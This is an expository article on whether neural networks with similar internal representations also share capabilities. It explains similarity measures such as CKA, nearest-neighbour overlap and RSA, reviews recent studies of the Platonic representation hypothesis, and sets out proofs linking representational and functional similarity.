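# Whether AI systems that share internal representations also share capabilities

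## What it means to share a representation and to share a capability

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and together they form a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Separately trained networks often represent the same inputs in similar ways, even when they start from different random weights or learn from different data. Similar representations don't by themselves show that two networks can do the same things, because a capability depends on the whole system and a representation is only an intermediate stage of its computation.

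In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four image classifiers that had the same architecture and training photographs and differed only in their random initial weights. Their accuracies were nearly equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers matched each unit in one network with the most strongly correlated unit in another. Many units in the first layer had near-perfect matches, but for others the best match had a correlation of around 0.3. The networks were therefore about equally accurate even though their features were only partly the same.

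### Representations, readouts and capabilities

The readout is the later part of a network, which turns a representation into an output. In a simple classifier it can be a single layer. In a large language model, where the readout starts depends on which layer a researcher is studying. If it is layer 20 of 60, the readout is the remaining 40 layers. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call the part that produces the representation the encoder and the readout the task head. They point out that two representations with identical information about a task give equivalent predictions only if both heads can extract all of it.

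Engineers usually take "representation" to mean any internal encoding of the data, and the similarity measurements below concern representations in this sense. Philosophers of mind use the word more strictly. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that what an internal state represents depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it.

A capability is what a system can reliably do on a class of tasks under stated resources. One right answer or one benchmark score does not establish a capability. The resources matter because a model may succeed with a short document but fail with a long one, or succeed only when it can write out intermediate text before answering (a "chain of thought", which gives it more steps of computation). Two classes of task are especially useful for comparing systems. Retrieval means finding and reproducing a specific item given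 earlier in the context, such as a phone number from page three of a long file. State tracking means maintaining a correct record of something's current condition as it changes, such as which cup hides the ball after twenty swaps.

### How three architectures carry the past forward

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, a model needs some record of the earlier ones, and architectures differ in the record they keep.

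Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer. For each token, an attention layer computes a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. The output at position *t* is a weighted average of all the values so far:

$$y_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\,v_i$$

The model gives most of the attention weight to a past token whose key closely matches the current query. It stores every key and value in a cache, with one entry per token. *Spool* (2026), which describes a system for streaming video, says these separate entries allow precise retrieval. The drawback is that the cache grows with every token.

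A state-space model keeps a matrix *S* of fixed size and updates it at each step. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, write the update as follows, apart from a term that passes the current input straight through:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}A_t+v_tB_t,\qquad y_t=S_tq_t$$

Here *A* controls how the old state changes and *B* controls how the new token enters it. In Mamba-2, a widely used design, *A* amounts to a single number between 0 and 1 that the model recomputes for each token (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Mamba-3*). If that number stayed at 0.99, a token's contribution would shrink to less than 1% of its original size after 500 steps.

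Stored items can fade, and they can also interfere with each other. Suppose *A* leaves the state unchanged and *B* is the token's key. The output is then the sum of all past values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. A query for one item also returns a bit of every other item whose key overlaps with the query, and at most 128 keys can avoid overlapping when each key has 128 dimensions.

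A hybrid combines recurrent layers with some full-attention layers. Lahoti and colleagues describe Transformers as the industry standard, but hybrids are now mainstream too. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear use three recurrent layers for each attention layer, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), and *PrefixChain* (2026) gives the same ratio for Qwen3.8-27B. For 1.5-billion-parameter models reading 128,000 tokens, *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) lists 25.77 GB of memory for a Transformer's cache and 26 MB for Mamba-2's state, about a thousandth as much. A hybrid with three attention layers needs a 3.22 GB cache plus a small fixed state.

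Such differences may not show up in an average score. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced half the attention layers of the Transformer Qwen3-32B with recurrent ones and briefly retrained the resulting hybrid. On reasoning benchmarks, the hybrid scored within about 1% of the original Transformer given the same extra training. This is good evidence about those benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether both models can copy an exact line from a very long document.

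### Measuring whether two representations match

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) brought the question to wide attention in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and different kinds of input, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall and the networks recovering the world that casts them. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) has since challenged the evidence on the grounds that larger models also produce more similarity by chance. Huh and colleagues also remark that AI systems are growing more alike in their capabilities, but their hypothesis is about representations, meaning how networks arrange inputs.

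Comparing two networks unit by unit rarely works, since the order of units is arbitrary and the layers may differ in width. Most measures therefore compare relations among inputs, such as whether both networks place the same pairs of inputs close together.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does this for all pairs at once. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' activations for the same *n* inputs, one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version is

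$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars with *F* mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each network yields a table of inner products between its vectors for every pair of inputs, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. The score runs from 0 to 1.

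CKA does not change when the whole space is rotated or scaled uniformly, but it does change when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this on purpose. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map gives the same score to any two full-rank representations with at least as many units as there are inputs. But changing the weights of a network's next layer can exactly undo a stretch, so two networks can compute the same function and still get a low CKA score.

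CKA can be a poor guide to whether two networks contain the same information, as a toy example shows. Suppose three unrelated features *a*, *b* and *c* each have variance 1. If one network represents inputs as (10*a*, *b*) and another as (10*a*, *c*), their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, although the second lacks the information needed for any task that depends on *b*. The representations (10*a*, *b*) and (*a*, 10*b*) contain the same information, equally easy to extract with a linear map, but their CKA is only 0.02. CKA gives most of its weight to the directions with the largest variance, and the information a task needs may lie along other directions.

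Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at close pairs. For each input *i*, take its *k* closest neighbours in each network, count how many appear in both sets, divide by *k*, and average over the inputs:

$$m_{NN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours among about a thousand inputs, so two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. They chose this measure after CKA showed only a very weak trend, arguing that the exact distance between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. The overlap, like CKA, is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling. It also does not depend on the distances between distant pairs or the order of the neighbours within each set, so two networks could form the same small clusters, arrange them quite differently and still score close to 1.

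Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience, where *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, set out the procedure. A researcher collects the activation pattern for each input, fills a table *D* with the distance between every two patterns, and correlates the tables of the two systems:

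$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\left(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

*Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* compares representational similarity analysis (RSA) to asking whether Madison, Wisconsin and São Paulo have similar layouts despite their difference in size. Differences in scale don't affect the result, and neither do rotations if the distances are straight-line distances. Many researchers use a rank correlation, which keeps only the order of the distances. RSA counts near and far pairs equally, so a disagreement confined to a few close neighbours barely changes the score.

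These scores also depend on which inputs researchers choose and how they turn each one into a single vector. To compare language models with vision models, Huh and colleagues fed the language models image captions and averaged the activations over each caption's tokens. This is a reasonable way to test whether captions and pictures have similar neighbours. It cannot show whether a model could recover the fortieth token of a long document, because averaging mixes the tokens together and the captions don't test that ability.

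### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's representations to see whether some fact can be read from them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses a probe that takes a representation *h* and computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), which gives a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, *W* and *b*, and leaves the network unchanged.

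Probes measure how accessible information is, not whether it is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but a person who has to escape the lion can use only the photograph.

A high probe score doesn't by itself show that a network has learned a property or uses it. On a task of recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through layers with random, untrained weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that a flexible probe can also memorise its training labels, so researchers run control tasks with randomly assigned labels and check how much better the probe does on the real ones. Even with good controls, a probe shows only that information is available at some layer. The probe is trained separately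 from the network, whose own readout may not use that information. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property of sentences that was useless for the task the network had learned.

### Four things two systems can share

Two systems can share a representation but differ in capability, or share a capability but use different representations. For example, two railway clerks with identical notes on train times can both say when the 9:15 reaches York. Only one can work out the latest departure that still makes a connection after two changes, because the other can only look up single trains. If the more capable clerk's notes were sorted by destination instead of by hour, that clerk would still give the same answers.

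The geometry of a representation is how a system's internal states for different inputs are arranged relative to one another, which is what CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap and RSA measure. Its features are the facts that a probe can read directly from those states. Kriegeskorte and Kievit make the same distinction for brains, since many different geometries allow the same categories to be told apart. An algorithm is the procedure the system uses to get from those facts to an answer. A capability is the range of questions the system can reliably answer in the time available.

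Two systems can match in one of these respects and differ in the others. The toy networks above can share almost all their geometry but differ in a readable feature, or share every readable feature but almost no geometry. Two people can add a column of figures by different methods and both always get the right answer. Two systems can follow the same lookup procedure but differ in range if one keeps a growing record and the other keeps one of fixed size.

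The clerk analogy is misleading in one respect because somebody else wrote the clerks' notes, whereas training shapes a network's representations and its readout together. A network gains little from storing a fact that its later layers cannot use, so similar representations are some evidence of similar use. The strength of this evidence is uncertain because probes also find properties that were useless for the network's task.

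### Three readings of "implies"

The claim that shared representations imply shared capabilities can mean that one logically entails the other, so that if two networks' representations match to some standard, their capabilities must match too. A single counterexample would refute this. If we copy a capable image classifier and fill the copy's last layer with random weights, every representation below that layer is identical in the two networks. All three measures therefore give a perfect score, but the copy's answers are no better than guesses. An entailment could hold only with added conditions on the readout.

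The claim can also be a statistical prediction about a given pair of models. For example, if two models score 0.8 on a similarity measure and another two score 0.3, the first pair would be expected to be closer in an ability such as state tracking. A rare exception would not refute this kind of claim. Testing it requires many pairs of models and a check on whether similarity improves predictions already based on the models' size, training data and general benchmark scores.

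Finally, the claim that shared representations go with shared capabilities can describe a joint trend, in which models become more similar and more capable over the same period. Similarly, children's shoe size and reading ability both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't predict reading ability among children of the same age.

Huh and colleagues sorted 78 vision models by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve, and their main result was that models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. Their explanation is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so models that master many tasks have less room to differ. Both the finding and the explanation go only from capability to similarity.

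Even if all capable models have similar representations, it does not follow without further facts that a model similar to a capable one is also capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 models are capable and that every two capable models are similar. That makes 190 similar pairs. There are also 1,600 pairs of one capable and one weak model, and if a quarter of those are similar, they add another 400. In about two thirds of the similar pairs that include a capable model, the other model is then weak.

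The reverse inference, from similarity to capability, needs evidence about weak models. If they rarely resemble strong ones, then resemblance to a strong model is a good sign. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of weak vision models in their sample were scattered. But 49 of the 78 vision models were small networks that had each learned from a different set of real or synthetic images, so differences in training data may explain part of the scatter. They also report that language models more similar to DINOv2, a vision model, did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Those language models differed in size and general quality, so it is hard to tell whether similarity and test scores are directly linked or both simply rise in larger, better models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity has appeared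 only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap.

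## How similar the representations of released models are

How much structure released models share depends on the measure, whether the two models process the same kind of data, and how small the differences between test inputs are. Researchers have revised the 2024 findings on all three points.

### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues measured the trend among vision models described above using neighbour overlap on 1,000 photographs of places. They also compared vision models with language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest overlap. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, a vision model that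 learns from captioned images, had the highest overlap.

The scores were low, reaching only 0.16 out of 1. On average, an image and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between these scores and 1 was noise or a real difference between the models.

These scores come from activations averaged over each caption's tokens. Huh and colleagues also tried using only the last token, from which a language model of this kind predicts the next word. They found no strong similarity when the input was just the caption. When they put the caption into a prompt that ended by asking what the image showed, the last token gave trends similar to those from averaging, with slightly lower scores.

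### Similarity that arises by chance

A larger model can score higher without resembling the other model more closely. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* traces this to width and depth. Width is the number of dimensions in a representation. When there are many dimensions and few inputs, even unrelated representations get a high CKA. For two sets of pure random noise with *n* inputs and *d* dimensions each, the expected linear CKA is about

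$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, noise with 128 dimensions scores about 0.11, while noise with 8,192 dimensions, the width of the largest language models in the comparison, scores about 0.89. The inflation is smaller for real representations because they vary mostly along a few directions.

Deeper networks tend to get higher similarity scores by chance, because researchers usually report the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs, while an 80-layer and a 40-layer network have 3,200. The highest of 3,200 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144.

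The paper's correction uses shuffling. It keeps one model's representations in order, shuffles the other's so that captions no longer match their images, and repeats the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, it finds the threshold *τ* that only 5% of the chance scores exceed. An observed score *s* then becomes

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

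A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction cut the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's quality from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. This measure had little inflation to remove, because the overlap expected by chance for *k* neighbours among *n* inputs is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width of the representations. Better language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models, but the distances between neighbours did not become more similar. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no similarity after correction. The paper therefore proposes that only neighbourhoods converge, and calls this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, after Plato's student.

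This is good evidence that the neighbourhood trend is not an artefact of model size. The evidence against a global trend is a little weaker, since a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation for why networks agree more about which objects are neighbours than about longer distances. If every network represents an object as a weighted sum of its attributes, such as "animal", "striped" and "large", but the weights differ between networks, then objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in every network, while the longer distances will vary with the weights. The paper also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, so a similarity score partly reflects how often the test inputs appear in training data.

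### How near the nearest neighbours are

Among 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of an input are the closest 1%, but they may not be very close to it. If the set contains only a few vehicles, they will be among a car's nearest neighbours in both a vision model and a language model, even if the two models arrange cars very differently.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how often the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA pick the same nearest neighbours as the set of candidates grows. With ten neighbours per item, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. A larger set can give each model a closer match, but not necessarily the same one. For example, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make of car.

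Agreeing on ten items out of 15 million is much harder, so some decline is expected. But on the same test, the overlaps for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The fall for mixed pairs therefore reflects a real difference in how vision and language models arrange similar inputs. When Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the set, so that it always held the closest 1%, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. Among a million candidates, better language models tended to match vision models more closely when the neighbourhood held the closest 1%, but not when it held only ten items.

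Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" similarity that survived the shuffling correction is agreement about broad categories. The two results are compatible, since the correction shows that the overlap exceeds chance and the larger candidate sets show how coarse it is. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) formally orders the criteria for similarity by strictness. On this account, the Platonic hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker criteria.

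Missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole gap, because longer captions only partly close it. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write detailed descriptions of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Similarity between vision and language models stopped rising once the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the similarity between two vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% on RSA, which gives more weight to the finer arrangement.

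### Caption quality and newer models

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend predicted later models. They measured 55 language models and fitted a line to the ones Huh and colleagues had used. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average for every model. On tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

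Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of the weakening to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 and correlated each model's overlap with DINOv3 with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions from the DOCCI dataset. It was still 0.59 when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clean content seems to matter more than length.

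These figures are imprecise because they come from only 21 models. The 95% interval around 0.46 runs from about 0.03 to 0.74, which includes 0.66. The test also used ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, so it supports a continuing trend only in coarse similarity.

The trend also depends on the capability. Similarity to DINOv3 on the DOCCI descriptions correlated with scores on ARC (school science questions) at 0.73, but did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K (math word problems). Huh and colleagues, however, had earlier reported that models closer to DINOv2 did better on GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that ARC and MMLU draw on knowledge about the world that pictures also convey, while arithmetic reasoning does not.

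Even a clean caption describes only part of a scene. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, estimates how much this lowers the scores by using several captions of the same scene. He treats a model's representation of a caption as a part common to all captions of the scene plus a part specific to that caption. If the caption-specific parts are unrelated across captions and to the images, the observed similarity factorises:

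$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\times A_{\text{image}}\times A_{\text{text}}$$

CKA* is the similarity between the common parts, and each *A* is a reliability between 0 and 1. For example, the language model Pythia-6.9B had an observed CKA of 0.407 with a large DINOv2 model on 3,200 photographs. The text reliability was 0.606 and the image reliability was 1, so the corrected similarity was 0.407/0.606, or 0.67.

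The correction changed the order of the models. MiniLM, a 22-million-parameter network that turns sentences into vectors and cannot write text, had a higher observed CKA than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models. Much of its lead came from giving similar vectors to different captions of the same scene. On 5,000 video clips, the correction put it behind two of the three large models. Within the Pythia family, observed similarity fell as the models grew, mainly because their text reliability fell. Corrected similarity rose slightly on the photographs and stayed roughly flat on the videos.

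Kutlu chose his tests in advance, and the results were mixed. On the videos, an estimate from two captions predicted the similarity for 6, 12 and 18 averaged captions to within 0.004 on average. On the photographs, the same kind of prediction did not meet its precision target. The correction can produce meaningless values when reliability is very low. For one early layer, it raised the CKA from an observed 0.004 to 0.919.

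The correction may remove too much to be useful for judging capability. It removes the caption-specific part of a representation, which includes accidents of wording but also which details the caption mentions, and answering a question may depend on one of those details. Pairs of language models had a median CKA of 0.574 when both read the same caption, 0.193 when they read different captions of the same image, and 0.865 after correction. The corrected figure shows that the models represent the gist of a scene very similarly, but not that they represent a particular sentence alike.

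### Language models compared with one another

Vision and language models learn from different data, so their differences in detail are unsurprising. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) looked for the same pattern among language models alone. Eight of their 16 models were encoders (BERT and its relatives), which read a whole text at once. Two were versions of GPT-2, and six were newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave every model the same sentences and averaged the activations in its next-to-last layer over each sentence's tokens.

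Ordinary RSA gives one score for all pairs of sentences. Wu and Khosla's neighbourhood-weighted version can concentrate on close pairs:

$$\mathrm{NW\text{-}RSA}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2\ \sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}}$$

Here *ũ* and *ṽ* are the ranks of the distance between sentences *i* and *j* in the two models, each minus its weighted average. The weight *W* is 1 if either sentence is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. When *k* covers every sentence, the result is ordinary RSA.

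On 10,000 sentences from the web, the average score was about 0.53 over all pairs. It fell to 0.31 when each neighbourhood held 20% of the sentences and to about 0.10 when it held 0.5%, or 50 sentences. The language models' representations were therefore fairly similar in which sentences were close together and which were far apart, but much less similar in the order of distances within a neighbourhood.

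The score of 0.10 for close pairs probably overstates how much the models disagree. Correlations tend to shrink when the data cover a narrow range, and close pairs cover a narrow range of distances. The rule for choosing pairs also admits those that are close in one model but not in the other, which lowers the score further. The low score does show some disagreement, because two identical models would score 1 at every scale.

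Another of Wu and Khosla's experiments supports this reading. They wrote groups of 50 sentences with the same meaning and computed ordinary RSA within each group. The average was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 for unrelated sentences. The average was 0.33 for groups with the same grammatical form but different content. The models thus arranged rewordings of a single statement in moderately similar ways.

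Wu and Khosla then altered the sentences for one model only. They compared model A's distances between original sentences with model B's distances from original sentences to altered ones. If an alteration hardly moves a sentence's representation in model B, the score stays the same.

Changing a sentence's logical scope, for instance from "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, for instance from "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", barely changed it. Changing how clauses were nested or the order of two sentences also had little effect.

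Part of the contrast may come from vocabulary, because the logical changes replace words and the swaps keep the same ones. But the effect of logical scope grew through the middle layers, which suggests the representations also reflect the change in meaning. Averaging over tokens also partly hides word order. Scrambling all the words of a sentence still cut the score from 0.47 to 0.22, while a paraphrase only lowered it to 0.44.

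The models' representations were somewhat similar even for text without meaning. RSA was 0.31 on lists of invented words, compared with 0.38 on lists of real words. Some of the shared geometry must therefore come from features such as spelling or length.

### Why fine distinctions matter for capability

A global similarity score can almost entirely miss the small details that often separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that confuses "The president advised the doctor" with "The doctor advised the president" cannot correctly identify who gave the advice, and a proof with one wrong sign fails even if every other line is correct.

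Suppose a test set contains 1,000 sentences in 500 pairs, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in the detail that decides the answer. Only 500 of the 499,500 distances that RSA compares, or 0.1%, are within a pair. Suppose also that one network separates the sentences in each pair slightly, while another gives them identical representations and so cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. The other 99.9% of the distances could still be nearly the same in both networks, in which case RSA would be close to 1. Nearest-neighbour overlap would not reveal the difference either, because each sentence's nearest neighbour is its partner in both networks.

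Released models may represent details that a score has little sensitivity to. For example, a language model may distinguish the roles of president and doctor in its representations of single tokens, but averaging over tokens blurs the distinction. Similar models may also share fine structure on some inputs. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered long descriptions of images within the same ImageNet category almost identically, with RSA between 0.94 and 0.98. These scores are far above Wu and Khosla's, probably because the descriptions were longer and the models were less varied.

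### Which similarity, between which models, on which inputs

| Models compared | Inputs | Measure | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 1,024 Wikipedia images | Overlap of ten neighbours | Up to 0.54 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two language models | 1,024 Wikipedia captions | Overlap of ten neighbours | About 0.5 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Vision and language | 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions | Overlap of ten neighbours | Up to 0.14 | Herbst and colleagues |
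| Vision and language | 1,024 images with clean captions | Overlap of ten neighbours | Above 0.3 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Vision and language | 15 million candidates from the web | Overlap of ten neighbours | 0.008 | Koepke and colleagues |
| 16 language models | 10,000 web sentences, all pairs | RSA | 0.53 | Wu and Khosla |
| 16 language models | 10,000 web sentences, nearest 0.5% | Neighbourhood-weighted RSA | 0.10 | Wu and Khosla |

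The best-supported claim is that the representations of vision and language models match on broad categories well above chance, and that stronger language models tend to match vision models more closely when the captions are informative. Models that process the same kind of data usually, but not always, have much more similar representations. On Kutlu's photographs, the large DINOv2 model had a CKA of 0.68 with a network trained to classify images, but only about 0.12 with networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

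There is much less evidence that models converge on a single detailed representation, and these tests leave out some important cases. The only language models that Wu and Khosla, Kutlu, and Herbst and colleagues compared were Transformers, and the inputs were single sentences or captions. The scores therefore can't show whether a Transformer and a state-space model represent the same long document similarly.

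## What can be proved about the step from representation to capability

Released models have only partly similar representations, but it is possible to prove what would follow from a perfect match. Two papers prove results that seem opposed, but both hold because "similar" and "function" have different meanings in each paper. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similar representations are equally useful for every task whose answer depends only on the input. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that networks with similar representations can compute different functions, and that networks with dissimilar representations can compute the same one.

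### Similarity as equal information about the input

Almudévar and Ortega define similarity by what two representations reveal about the input, whatever their geometry. Let *X* be the input and *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ its representations in two networks. Write *H*(*X* | *Z*₁) for the uncertainty about the input, in bits, that remains for someone who knows *Z*₁. The conditional mutual information

$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=H(X\mid Z_1)-H(X\mid Z_1,Z_2)$$

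is the further uncertainty that *Z*₂ removes. The two representations are similar if this quantity is zero and stays zero when *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ trade places, so that neither adds anything to the other.

For example, suppose the input is a playing card. One system records its suit and rank, and another numbers the cards from 1 to 52. The records look different, but each determines the other, so they are similar in this sense. A third system records only colour and rank, which leaves two possible cards, so the full record adds one bit.

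Functional similarity on a task *Y* has the same definition with *Y* in place of *X*. The suit-and-rank record and the colour-and-rank record are functionally similar on the question "Is the card red?" but not on "Is the card a heart?"

To get from one definition to the other, suppose *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are similar and *Y* = *f*(*X*) is any question that the input settles. For someone who knows *Z*₁, learning *Z*₂ reveals nothing more about *X*. It therefore can't reveal anything more about *Y*, because *Y* is computed from *X* alone. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, the principle that processing data cannot add information about its source:

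$$0\le I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)\le I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=0$$

The same argument works with *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ exchanged. Each possible answer then has the same probability given *Z*₁ as given *Z*₂, so the best predictions from the two representations are identical.

The converse does not hold, because two networks can hold the same information about a task and differ in everything irrelevant to it, as the card records do for the question about colour. Almudévar and Ortega also show that similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser version of it. For example, representations that are equally good for identifying a bird's species are equally good for identifying its family. Similarity about the whole input is the extreme case, where the task is to reconstruct the input exactly.

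### Why the perfect readout matters

The guarantee assumes a perfect readout, which extracts everything a representation contains, but real readouts can extract much less. A document and a copy encrypted with a fixed key contain the same information, so they are similar by this definition, and a perfect readout could answer the same questions from either. A person without the key could read only the original.

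Under the definition, any layer that preserves all the information in the input also counts as similar to the raw input. A network with random weights can have such a layer, and so can a highly capable model. The theorem correctly implies that a perfect readout could do equally well from either layer, but we can infer little from this about what either network can do.

If *X* is a single sentence, the theorem covers only questions about single sentences. It doesn't show that two models retain the same information from a 100,000-token document, where architecture limits how much a fixed-size state can hold and how many steps of computation a readout can perform.

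### Readouts of limited power

Almudévar and Ortega therefore prove a version for readouts from a restricted family *V*, such as all linear maps. In this version, two representations are similar if some function in *V* converts the first exactly into the second and another converts the second back into the first.

Restricting the readout to linear classifiers can change whether two representations count as similar. Suppose every input has a topic *t* and a correct answer *a*, which are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1. One network stores (*t*, *a*), and another stores *t* and the product *ta*. Both contain the same information, since multiplying the second network's coordinates gives *a*, so a readout that can multiply gets every answer right from either network. A linear classifier gets every answer right from the first network but at most three quarters right from the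 second.

The theorem for limited readouts requires *V* to be closed under composition, meaning that applying one permitted function after another always gives a permitted function. Linear maps meet this condition, but networks with exactly two layers generally don't, because composing two of them gives a network with more layers.

Under this condition the proof is short. Let *h*₂ be the second network's readout, and let *ψ* be a function in *V* that turns *Z*₁ into *Z*₂. Then

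$$h_2(\psi(Z_1))=h_2(Z_2)$$

for every input. Applying *ψ* and then *h*₂ is itself a permitted readout, so the first representation supports the second network's answers exactly. Stitching experiments build this kind of combination from real networks.

Real representations rarely match exactly, so Almudévar and Ortega also define a continuous score. It is the share of the variance in one representation that the best function in *V* can predict from the other:

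$$S_V(Z_1\to Z_2)=1-\frac{\min_{\psi\in V}\mathbb{E}\lVert Z_2-\psi(Z_1)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_2)}$$

The score is the lower of the values computed in the two directions. Enlarging *V*, the set of allowed functions, can raise the score but never lower it. For the representations (*t*, *a*) and (*t*, *ta*), the score is 0.5 with linear maps and 1 with functions that can multiply.

In tests on simple fully connected vision networks, CKA closely tracked the version of this score that allows only rotation and uniform scaling, so CKA is a reasonable estimate of the score for such networks. The tests did not include Transformers, and the guarantee applies only when the score is exactly 1.

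### One function with many representations

Braun and colleagues study a network simple enough to solve completely. It has two layers and no nonlinear function between them:

$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat y=W_2h$$

Here *x* is the input, *h* the hidden representation and *ŷ* the output. Now take any invertible matrix *Q*, replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁, and replace *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The hidden layer becomes *Qh*, but the output stays the same for every input, because the two changes cancel:

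$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x=W_2W_1x$$

Braun and colleagues judge similarity by the table of inner products between the hidden vectors for each pair of inputs. CKA also starts from this table. If the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors, multiplying them by *Q* changes the table from *H*ᵀ*H* to *H*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*QH*. Rotations and reflections don't change the table, but other choices of *Q* can alter it drastically.

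Suppose one network's hidden layer holds (10*t*, *a*) and its readout returns the second coordinate. A second network rescales the hidden layer to (*t*, 10*a*), and its readout returns the second coordinate divided by ten. Both networks always output *a*, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

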